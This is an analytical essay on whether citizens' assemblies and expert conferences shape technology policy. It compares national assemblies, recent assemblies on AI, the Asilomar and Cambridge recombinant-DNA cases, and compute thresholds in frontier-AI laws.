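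OpenAI's new monitoring could provide a better test, because it takes computing power that the company could otherwise use to make its models more capable. A rival without such monitoring might overtake OpenAI next year. If independent evaluators could then confirm that OpenAI had kept the monitoring running on every model it had promised to cover, although no law required it, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's explanation would be hard to defend. If OpenAI cut the monitoring back and cited its competitors, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause, the sceptics would have a second clear case.

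## Do governments act on what open assemblies recommend?

When a government convenes a citizens' assembly, it promises to do something with the members' recommendations. Some governments promise only to read them, while others promise a referendum. Supporters of assemblies cite Ireland, where voters repealed a constitutional ban on abortion 13 months after an assembly voted for change. Sceptics cite France, where the members of a climate convention rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The governments of Ireland, France, British Columbia and East Belgium each promised something different.

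### What four governments promised

In the July 2016 resolution that set up its assembly, Ireland's parliament required a committee of both houses to study the assembly's report and the government to then answer each recommendation. If the government accepted any that needed a referendum, it had to say when it expected to hold one. A judge chaired the assembly, whose 99 members were chosen to match the electorate. One subject they considered was the Eighth Amendment, which had given a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life since 1983. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, most of them with a time limit. Voters repealed the amendment by 66.4% to 33.6% on 25 May 2018, and by the end of the year parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

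Campaigners had already sought a referendum for years, so the assembly didn't create the demand for change. But it showed nervous legislators that ordinary people who studied the question would go further than most parties had proposed. The assembly also recommended fixed-term parliaments, but no government has held a referendum on them.

In 2019 Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and ministries and parliament then rewrote many of the others.

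Counts of how many proposals survived differ. In early 2021 the government treated about half of the remaining 146 as already in force and the rest as under way. The environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged. Much of the gap comes from proposals that the government adopted in a weaker form. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 ended them only where a train takes under two and a half. A minister can count that proposal as adopted, while a member can say the government filtered it. Macron also backed a referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution, but he never held it because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording.

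British Columbia guaranteed a referendum before its assembly on electoral reform began work. The assembly's 160 members deliberated for most of 2004 and voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation. In May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported it, with majorities in 77 of the 79 electoral districts. That would have passed comfortably in Ireland, where a referendum needs only a simple majority, but British Columbia's legislature had required 60%, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%. The province held the referendum it had promised, but a government that would prefer not to change can set terms for the vote that make change less likely.

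In the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 people, parliament has a permanent duty to respond to citizens' recommendations. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, the regional parliament voted unanimously in 2019 to set up a standing citizens' council. The council's 24 members, who serve for 18 months, choose subjects for separate assemblies drawn by lot. Parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations with the assembly's members, give reasons for any it rejects, and later report on what it has done about the rest. Parliament can still reject every recommendation, but the council is there the following year to ask what happened, which the members of a temporary assembly usually can't do.

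Macron's promise was the most generous of the four, but he had the least power to keep it, because a president cannot commit parliament to pass a law unaltered. The Irish and Belgian parliaments promised less, but their promises concerned their own procedures. British Columbia went furthest by handing the decision to voters. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) notes that assemblies with this kind of link to a binding decision remain relatively rare.

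### Five assemblies on AI

Most of the bodies that have convened assemblies on AI promised less than any of these governments.

| Assembly | Members | Subject | Who received the result | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, Britain, 2023 | A small group of the public | Mostly everyday use, with a review of the Bletchley summit | The public and organisations at a fringe event | None that can be traced to it |
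| Taiwan, March 2024 | 447 | Fraudulent advertisements made with AI | The digital ministry | A law requiring platforms to verify advertisers, July 2024 |
| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 | AI's effects on society and Europe's place in the industry | The Belgian government and the European Commission | Praise from officials, but no measure traced to it |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | Everyday use, work, education and copyright | Policymakers and society in general | None reported |
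| Snohomish County, Washington, May and June 2026 | 29 or 40 | The county's own use of AI | The county council | Formal recognition, but no law reported by November |

None of the five assemblies made frontier risk its main question. Lack of public interest doesn't explain this. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey conducted before the Swiss assembly, with letters sent to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 63% worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who worried about job losses.

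The Swiss organisers drew 40 members from the 177 respondents willing to attend for four days. The members chose their own issues and wrote 20 proposals, by the report's count. They wanted a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force on cybercrime. They came closest to frontier risk in the preamble, where they asked for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously. They did not say who should set those limits or test for them.

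The host, the EPFL AI Center, also had an interest in the outcome. It is part of EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, which helped develop the language model Apertus. One proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL and Apertus given as examples. The centre's co-director, Marcel Salathé, gave the opening lecture, and members on average finished with a more favourable view of AI than they started with. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently didn't feel steered, but a proposal to fund the host would be more credible if someone else had run the assembly.

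No Swiss authority had agreed to respond to the proposals. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes the report as a way to inform academic, institutional and political debate. Salathé hopes to repeat the exercise nationwide.

### Snohomish County's narrow question

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, started with a firmer commitment. In July 2025 its council voted 3-1 to use an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The council would formally receive the recommendations, according to *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* by the National Civic League, which ran the assembly. Receiving recommendations is a weak duty, but the council can pass county laws, and the assembly's question was about how county staff use AI, which the county controls.

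Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40, the number the organisers had planned for. Two local reports, KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026), give 29. The voting results support the lower figure. Each recommendation needed 80% to pass, and one against using AI to replace whole departments failed with 79%. If everyone voted, that is 23 votes out of 29, one short of passing, while no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79%.

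The members approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations. They want humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a new board of experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's systems. Several dozen other recommendations won more than half the votes, and the report lists them as having "broad support".

The narrow question frustrated some members. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject in their spare time, and the organisers agreed to attach them as an appendix. The organisers wanted the group to concentrate on what the county directly controls, which was reasonable because the council would have had nothing to vote on if the group had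 made a recommendation about the global AI industry. This trade-off is sharper for an assembly on frontier risk, because members' largest worries will usually lie outside the convener's powers.

The county's executive also kept county staff out of the sessions to protect the assembly's independence. As a result, members wrote rules for staff they hadn't been able to question. Nate Nehring, one of the two council members who sponsored the project, thought it would have been better to include the staff.

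Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's response on 13 July. The other sponsor, Jared Mead, had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. Both sponsors were due to speak at a public discussion of the assembly in early November. New America's announcement of the event described the recommendations but did not mention any that had become law. Four months is a short time for a county council, so this is not yet a failure.

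### Belgium's panel came after the law

The Belgian panel met too late to shape the EU's AI Act. The foreign ministry convened it during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, and its 60 members first met in February 2024, after European negotiators had settled the Act's content the previous December. The members concluded that deepfakes are a serious threat to society and belong in a higher risk category than the Act gives them. By then, changing the category would have meant reopening a law that had taken almost three years to negotiate.

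Officials received the panel's nine key messages warmly in May. The Belgian prime minister said the government would take them into account, and a senior European Commission official said the report would be useful to the next Commission. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, found that some of the ideas were already in the Act and that others, such as those on education, were new. None of them said which messages would lead to a change, and nobody had promised to answer each one.

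Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, call the result "citizenwashing", meaning the use of an assembly to make existing policy look publicly endorsed. The organisers asked for broad "visions" and described the panel as a message to society, not only to politicians. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. After members sounded critical of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

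The change of experts is the most damaging finding because it suggests the organisers had an answer in mind. The broader charge is that the panel served the interests of large technology companies. It rests partly on the similarity between the members' visions and EU policy on investment and competitiveness, but sixty Belgians could have sincerely wanted Europe to compete with the United States and China. The members also disagreed with the EU in places. A notice carried by the Press Club in Brussels conceded that EU policy did not sufficiently reflect their concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

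The People's Panel in Britain had even less chance of changing the text it discussed. Connected by Data, the group that now runs the secretariat of the Citizens' Track, organised it at the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the Bletchley summit. Governments released the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, two days before Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) reported the members' recommendations and their verdict on the summit. The members were glad that the declaration recognised the importance of AI safety, and that speakers had discussed jobs, education, elections and the creative industries.

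The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* welcomed that the British government's later response to its AI consultation covered some issues raised at the Fringe, including bias, privacy and skills. This is weak evidence of influence, since bias and privacy were standard subjects in British AI policy long before the Fringe, and any of its many speakers could have raised them.

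Taiwan has the best result of the five. Its digital ministry convened the assembly on scam advertisements in March 2024, when the government was already under pressure to stop them. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify who is paying for their advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister when the assembly met, credits it with helping to shape the law. Tang has an interest in saying so, and the government might well have acted anyway. But the members had a ministry ready to draft rules and a legislature able to pass them within four months.

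### When companies ask the public

An AI company can act on public advice faster than any legislature, because it can rewrite the rules for its own model at any time. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, in which about 1,000 people proposed and voted on statements about AI. The organisers recruited participants through their own networks and social media. The international group was far from representative of the public: just over half lived in Britain, about 65% were men, and about half worked in or around AI.

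Participants agreed easily on general priorities but much less on specific rules. They voted 195 to 74 against ChatGPT following the laws of a country that does not respect human rights, but 144 to 106 for AI tools to reflect local traditions in very religious countries. The votes don't settle what a company should do when those traditions conflict with somebody's rights. The team sent its findings to OpenAI. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot did not end in a robust decision, unlike the Taiwanese process it copied, which normally fed into parliament.

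Later, in August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a separate survey of about 1,000 people and used them to revise parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company chose which suggestions to accept.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with principles from the public had a small effect on a product. The company didn't sell the model it trained on those principles, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used in training. Anthropic did not consult the public on its new constitution of January 2026.

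Rose, who worked on public engagement at Meta, writes that a later version of Meta's programme has grown into a joint effort in which several companies ask people around the world how to design AI. But he thinks institutions treated many of the first experiments as "nice to have" and kept them apart from decision-makers. Companies asked people how a chatbot should talk about religion or disability, where companies give up little by following the advice. None of these exercises asked the public whether a company should build or release a more dangerous model.

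### Why some recommendations survive

Governments seem more likely to act on a recommendation when the authority has promised a definite next step, the body that receives the recommendation has the legal power to act on it, and that body still has a decision to make. Ireland's abortion recommendation met all three conditions. In France, parliament had the power to act and was about to debate a climate law, but Macron's promise set out no procedure to protect the proposals from revision. Belgium's AI panel was too late to influence the law it most wanted to change. No recipient had a duty to act on the Swiss members' recommendations.

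Power and timing were not enough in another EU case. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 randomly selected Europeans how to develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds", and it published its policy less than three months after they finished. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission acknowledged the panel in the policy but mostly cited its recommendations where they supported points it was already making. If the Commission had been obliged to answer each of the 23 recommendations, as East Belgium's parliament would be, it could still have rejected them, but readers would have known which ones it rejected and why.

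Promises to respond may not cause governments to act. A government that already wants a reform has every reason to promise an assembly a serious response, and would probably have passed the reform anyway. The same selection effect makes companies' summit promises hard to judge. It may explain part of the Irish result, but it explains British Columbia less well, because the government there bound itself to hold a referendum on the members' choice of system before knowing what they would choose. In Ireland, the government made the same promise about fixed-term parliaments as about abortion, yet the recommendation on fixed-term parliaments led to no change. A promised reply clearly isn't enough to get a recommendation adopted when few politicians care about it.

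The French convention is probably the closest of the four older cases to frontier AI. Abortion and voting systems divide people deeply, but reforming them doesn't take revenue from large companies. The French convention asked airlines, carmakers and builders to bear costs, and many of its proposals were scaled back. An assembly that asked OpenAI or Google to delay a model would meet at least as much resistance.

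Acting on a recommendation is harder still when a government lacks jurisdiction over the companies involved. Ireland could change its abortion law by itself, but a Swiss assembly that voted to limit the training of larger models would be asking its government to restrain companies in California. Only a few bodies, including the US Congress, California's legislature and the EU institutions, have much legal power over frontier developers, and none of them has asked an assembly how much frontier risk to allow.

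### A fair test for frontier AI

One of those bodies would have to ask a question it has the power to settle. California's legislature, for example, could ask an assembly what evidence of safety a developer should have to produce before releasing a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The legislature would commit beforehand to hold a recorded vote on the assembly's answer by a fixed date, and to give its reasons if it voted no.

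As with companies' promises, a fair test needs a record of what would have happened anyway, so the legislature's leaders and the governor would have to state their intentions publicly before the assembly met. The test would be informative if the assembly recommended something that the legislature's leaders had opposed and that developers would find expensive, such as a rule that a release must wait until the most pessimistic qualified evaluator is satisfied. If the legislature enacted that rule, or came close, it would be the first good evidence that an open assembly can change policy on frontier AI.

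A comparison would help separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the assembly. New York could put the same question to its residents and promise only to receive the report. If both states adopted about as many recommendations, California's guaranteed vote would look unimportant. If California adopted far more, sceptics could still attribute the gap to other differences between the states, but they would need to explain why those differences hadn't shown up in what the leaders said beforehand. Researchers would also have to wait more than a year before counting, since a first-year count would have missed British Columbia's second vote and the defeat of France's constitutional referendum.

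## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: a closed conference and a citizens' board on one dispute

Nobody has run a comparison like that on AI, but the 1970s dispute over genetic engineering came close to one. A closed conference of scientists in California and a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered the same technical dispute less than two years apart, and both produced rules.

### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

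In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium E. coli. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and E. coli lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object that SV40 could also make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might spread cancer. Although several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no visible change in cancer rates, Berg postponed the experiment.

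By 1973 researchers had an enzyme that let them splice DNA from almost any two organisms into what is called recombinant DNA. Some experts thought the laboratory strain of E. coli was too weak to survive in the human gut, while others feared that it could pick up a toxin gene or antibiotic resistance and pass it on. Nobody could reliably estimate the danger. Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that finding out would require the same experiments that might be hazardous. He is an interested witness, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules.

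On 18 July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers complied. The committee also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

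### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg took suggestions but chose the final list of participants himself. He admitted 16 journalists, who agreed not to file stories until the conference ended. That made Asilomar more open than the negotiations at an AI summit, where reporters see only the finished text.

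The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning military use, but the organisers kept this out of their draft. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

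The scientists who did attend disagreed sharply. A working group on bacterial DNA proposed strict and elaborate controls. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had helped launch the pause, now wanted to end it without such controls. The working group on viruses thought existing rules for cancer viruses would be enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and asked for specially weakened bacteria as well. A day later the whole group endorsed using weakened bacteria.

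The idea of using weakened bacteria made agreement possible. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued that researchers should not rely only on sealed rooms and filters, because they could also breed bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory. The conference then matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk, as described in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

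| Risk | An example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Combining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Safety cabinets, no sucking up liquids by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
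| High | Making a very virulent human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous germs | None adequate, so researchers should wait |

Berg and colleagues admitted that they had made these interim assignments without knowing the odds, and that later evidence might move the assignments up or down.

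Fear of outside control helped the scientists agree on a statement. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) includes an account by one of the four non-scientists present, whose task was to warn the others how severely society would punish them if a dangerous germ escaped. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might write the rules. The organisers spent that night drafting a statement. Shortly after noon the next day, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text. Stanley Cohen, who co-invented the technique, objected that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it.

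### Rules attached to grants

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories that received federal money. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They bound researchers as a condition of funding, so a university that ignored them risked losing its grants.

Companies had no grants to lose, and the American Scientific Affiliation notes that industrial research was less tightly regulated because it was privately funded. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings aimed at a federal law that would have closed this gap, but public alarm faded and Congress never passed one. The guidelines did last where they applied. Fredrickson reports no substantive relaxation of what the scientists had agreed until the end of 1978.

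### Cambridge asks its residents

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for this research. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were not scientists. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The halt covered only work requiring P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest of the NIH's four levels. The council later extended the halt by three months.

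It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the councillors (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members would spend its time fighting over the neutral ones. He saw no advantage in a board of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted that he could find qualified ones without fixed views.

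Sullivan chose nine residents instead, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. The city's health commissioner took the chair, and another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Because Sullivan picked the members himself rather than by lottery, the board was not a citizens' assembly in the modern sense. Berg had also decided who went to Asilomar, but he looked for people who did the research, whereas Sullivan wanted people with no stake in it.

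The board took more than four months, although The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* reported that it had two. Members met twice a week and ran the board like a jury, hearing both sides, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reported that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours.

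The board agreed unanimously in December that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some added requirements. Every P3 experiment would have to use bacteria weakened to a certified standard. Laboratories would have to train all their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to check whether bacteria were surviving in workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee would need an outside member approved by the city's health board.

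On 7 February 1977 the council put these proposals into an ordinance. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci tried to amend it into a complete ban and, when that failed, joined the other eight members in voting for it. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. It prohibited any work riskier than the board had approved and set up a permanent committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily afford, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

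### Two routes to similar rules

| | Asilomar and the NIH | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 225 days from the moratorium letter to interim rules, 23 months to full guidelines | 229 days from the first hearing to the ordinance |
| Time spent on evidence | Three and a half days | About 75 hours over four months |
| Whom the rules bound | Laboratories with federal money, across the country | Every laboratory in one city |
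| Who could enforce them | The NIH, through its grants | The city, through fines and closure |
| How scientists' disputes ended | Scientists argued, then voted | Scientists argued, then residents decided |

The open process was no slower than the closed one, even though it began with crowded public hearings. But the board was able to start from detailed guidelines that the NIH had just published, which grew out of Asilomar, and it adopted them with minor changes. Without them, the nine residents would probably have struggled to devise grades of containment.

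The scientists' pause also helped cause the dispute in Cambridge, where residents took it as an admission of guilt, according to Cambridge Day. The case is therefore a poor test of which format is better, but it is stronger evidence that the two can work in sequence. Experts can write a technical standard, and an elected body, advised by residents, can then decide whether it is strict enough and make it law.

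Cambridge handled disagreement among the scientists more convincingly than Asilomar did. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg later observed that people at Asilomar acknowledged the risks of other scientists' experiments but not of their own. The Cambridge board's members had no experiments to defend. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board in January 1977, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Wald's praise is stronger evidence because the decision went against him. However, in Cambridge Day's account, the scientists in favour had the more polished argument. They also had the better data, but a lay board might not always be able to distinguish a polished argument from a well-supported one.

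### What historians hold against Asilomar

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a triumph. Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, called it a landmark in scientists' social responsibility, and Berg said the guidelines that followed had been "remarkably effective". The absence of any disaster since then is weak evidence for either side, because the hazards may never have been real. Fredrickson sensibly excludes that evidence and asks readers to judge the conference by what people knew in 1975.

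The historians mainly criticise what the organisers excluded. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that Asilomar concentrated "on the means, not the ends", leaving out the genetic modification of humans and possible abuses of the research. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes an email in which another historian, Susan Wright, goes further. She calls the conference "an inherently political event", meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. In her view, that purpose made it essential to keep the larger questions out.

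The omission of biological weapons looks worst in retrospect. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA before the scientists met. A resolution by biologists would hardly have stopped a government that was preparing to break a treaty it had signed. Still, Meselson, who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon American biological weapons, could have told the scientists at Asilomar a good deal about the danger, but he was not there.

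Other critics object to who did the regulating. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, points out that the researchers who would have to follow the rules also set the agenda. The scholar Benjamin Hurlbut, in an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, accepts that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but thinks it eventually bred "reactive distrust". *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's frank account of the motive: researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

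Cambridge is the best test of that fear. The fear had some basis, since the city's public debate involved a mayor who wanted a ban and a temporary halt that passed by a single vote. But the residents who heard the evidence at length did not cripple the research, and the city ended up with restrictions close to the scientists' own.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, presents Asilomar as a solution to the problem AI developers face now, that nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. As with recombinant DNA, experts disagree about the odds of an AI disaster, and the test that would measure a danger can also cause it, as happened with OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. The Asilomar grades also resemble the tiers of safeguards in AI companies' safety frameworks, except that the conference decided which kinds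 of experiment belonged in which grade, while AI companies set their own thresholds.

Money is the biggest difference between Asilomar and AI today. Only about six of the scientists on the Asilomar list worked for companies or their research institutes, including Merck, Roche and General Electric. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says that venture capital poured into biotechnology after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own patents on federally funded research. Researchers then stopped discussing their work openly because they feared competitors would get results first. The article calls it doubtful that anyone could repeat the meeting with today's financial stakes. In AI, those stakes existed before the call for a pause. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) notes that scientists raised the alarm in the 1970s,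 whereas the heads of companies are raising it now.

A recent pause in biology suggests that many conditions must hold for a pause to succeed. In December 2024 scientists, some of whom had been working towards "mirror" bacteria, built from reversed versions of life's molecules, urged that nobody create them. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes their success so far to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial capital had gone into the dangerous work, the community was small, no state was racing to do it, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. Frontier AI plainly doesn't meet the conditions on capital and state rivalry. Recombinant DNA didn't meet the one on state rivalry either, though the scientists at Asilomar didn't know it.

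The analogy with the 1975 Asilomar conference has already misled people once. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting on AI at Asilomar, which produced a list of principles. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that this meeting copied the flaws of the 1975 model. The meeting also lacked that model's main strength, a funder ready to turn the conclusions into grant conditions the next day. The NIH could set conditions on most of the research in 1975 because it funded that research. Private investors fund frontier AI, so conditions on government research grants would miss nearly all of it.

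The Cambridge ordinance carries over better to AI because it applied regardless of who funded the work. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that when companies wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA, the council revived the review board to consider rules for them. The ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away. The Observer's account, by the director of the MIT Museum, says that biotechnology companies settled in Cambridge precisely because the ground rules were clear, which is too strong, since they also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. A city that tried the same thing today would have less hold over an AI developer than Cambridge had over a laboratory on Harvard's campus, because the developer could more easily train its models somewhere else.

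## How disputes over which models and which dangers count shape agreements

The scientists at Asilomar did not know how dangerous recombinant DNA was, but they still sorted experiments into risk grades and set precautions for each. Most negotiators on frontier AI have not got that far. They disagree about which models a rule should cover, which dangers it should address and how much danger is too much. Legislators have usually set a numerical threshold because they need a rule they can enforce, while summit hosts have usually left the threshold undefined because a specific number might deter some parties from signing.

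### Two thresholds, ten times apart

Laws most often define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore about 6 × N × D. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

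6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

This is more than twice the European threshold and less than a quarter of California's. The developer would have to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, but California's SB 53 would not apply to the model. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens.

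No one has shown that danger begins at either figure. When European negotiators settled on 10^25 in late 2023, it covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models. California's figure matches one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which probably covered no model that existed at the time.

Europe's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model is dangerous. A developer above it can argue that its model is not, and the Commission can designate a model below it. California's threshold is part of the legal definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside SB 53 however capable it is. Europe's version is more sensible, but the Commission and the companies may have to argue case by case over which models are dangerous, a question that legislators could not settle.

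### Why compute is a weakening guide

The case for using compute is practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that frontier development relies on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Officials can count chips and data centres more easily than they can measure a model's abilities, and a company knows in advance whether a rule will apply to it. The argument explicitly assumes that more compute and data will keep reliably improving the largest models.

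That assumption still holds, but it explains less of the progress than it used to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A company could let a finished model work ten times as long on each problem and get better results in mathematics or software without adding to the training total. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but not the computing power that a model uses to answer questions.

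Efficient design weakens the link further. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active for each token. Applied to the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models of the time. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover such a model would also cover many older and weaker ones.

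The American government has tried measuring ability instead. Trump's order of June 2026 required agencies to create a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as a "covered frontier model", according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). These tests would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed, but not a model that was poor at hacking and could help someone make a pathogen. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check where the line is. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that developers and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" capabilities differently, and that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part.

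### The exemption for open models

The largest gap in the American framework concerns which models it covers more than how it measures them. It exempts American open-weight models, according to Ramkumar's sources and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials told companies at the same meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt from testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

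For Chinese models, the exemption may matter less than it appears. The scheme is voluntary, few Chinese developers would hand an unreleased model to the American government, and American testers can download an open model after its release. Chinese open models have also usually lagged behind the best closed models, but The Straits Times describes a wave of them that rival top American models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. For American open models, the exemption seems backwards on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for them than for closed models, because nobody can recall the copies after someone finds a dangerous flaw.

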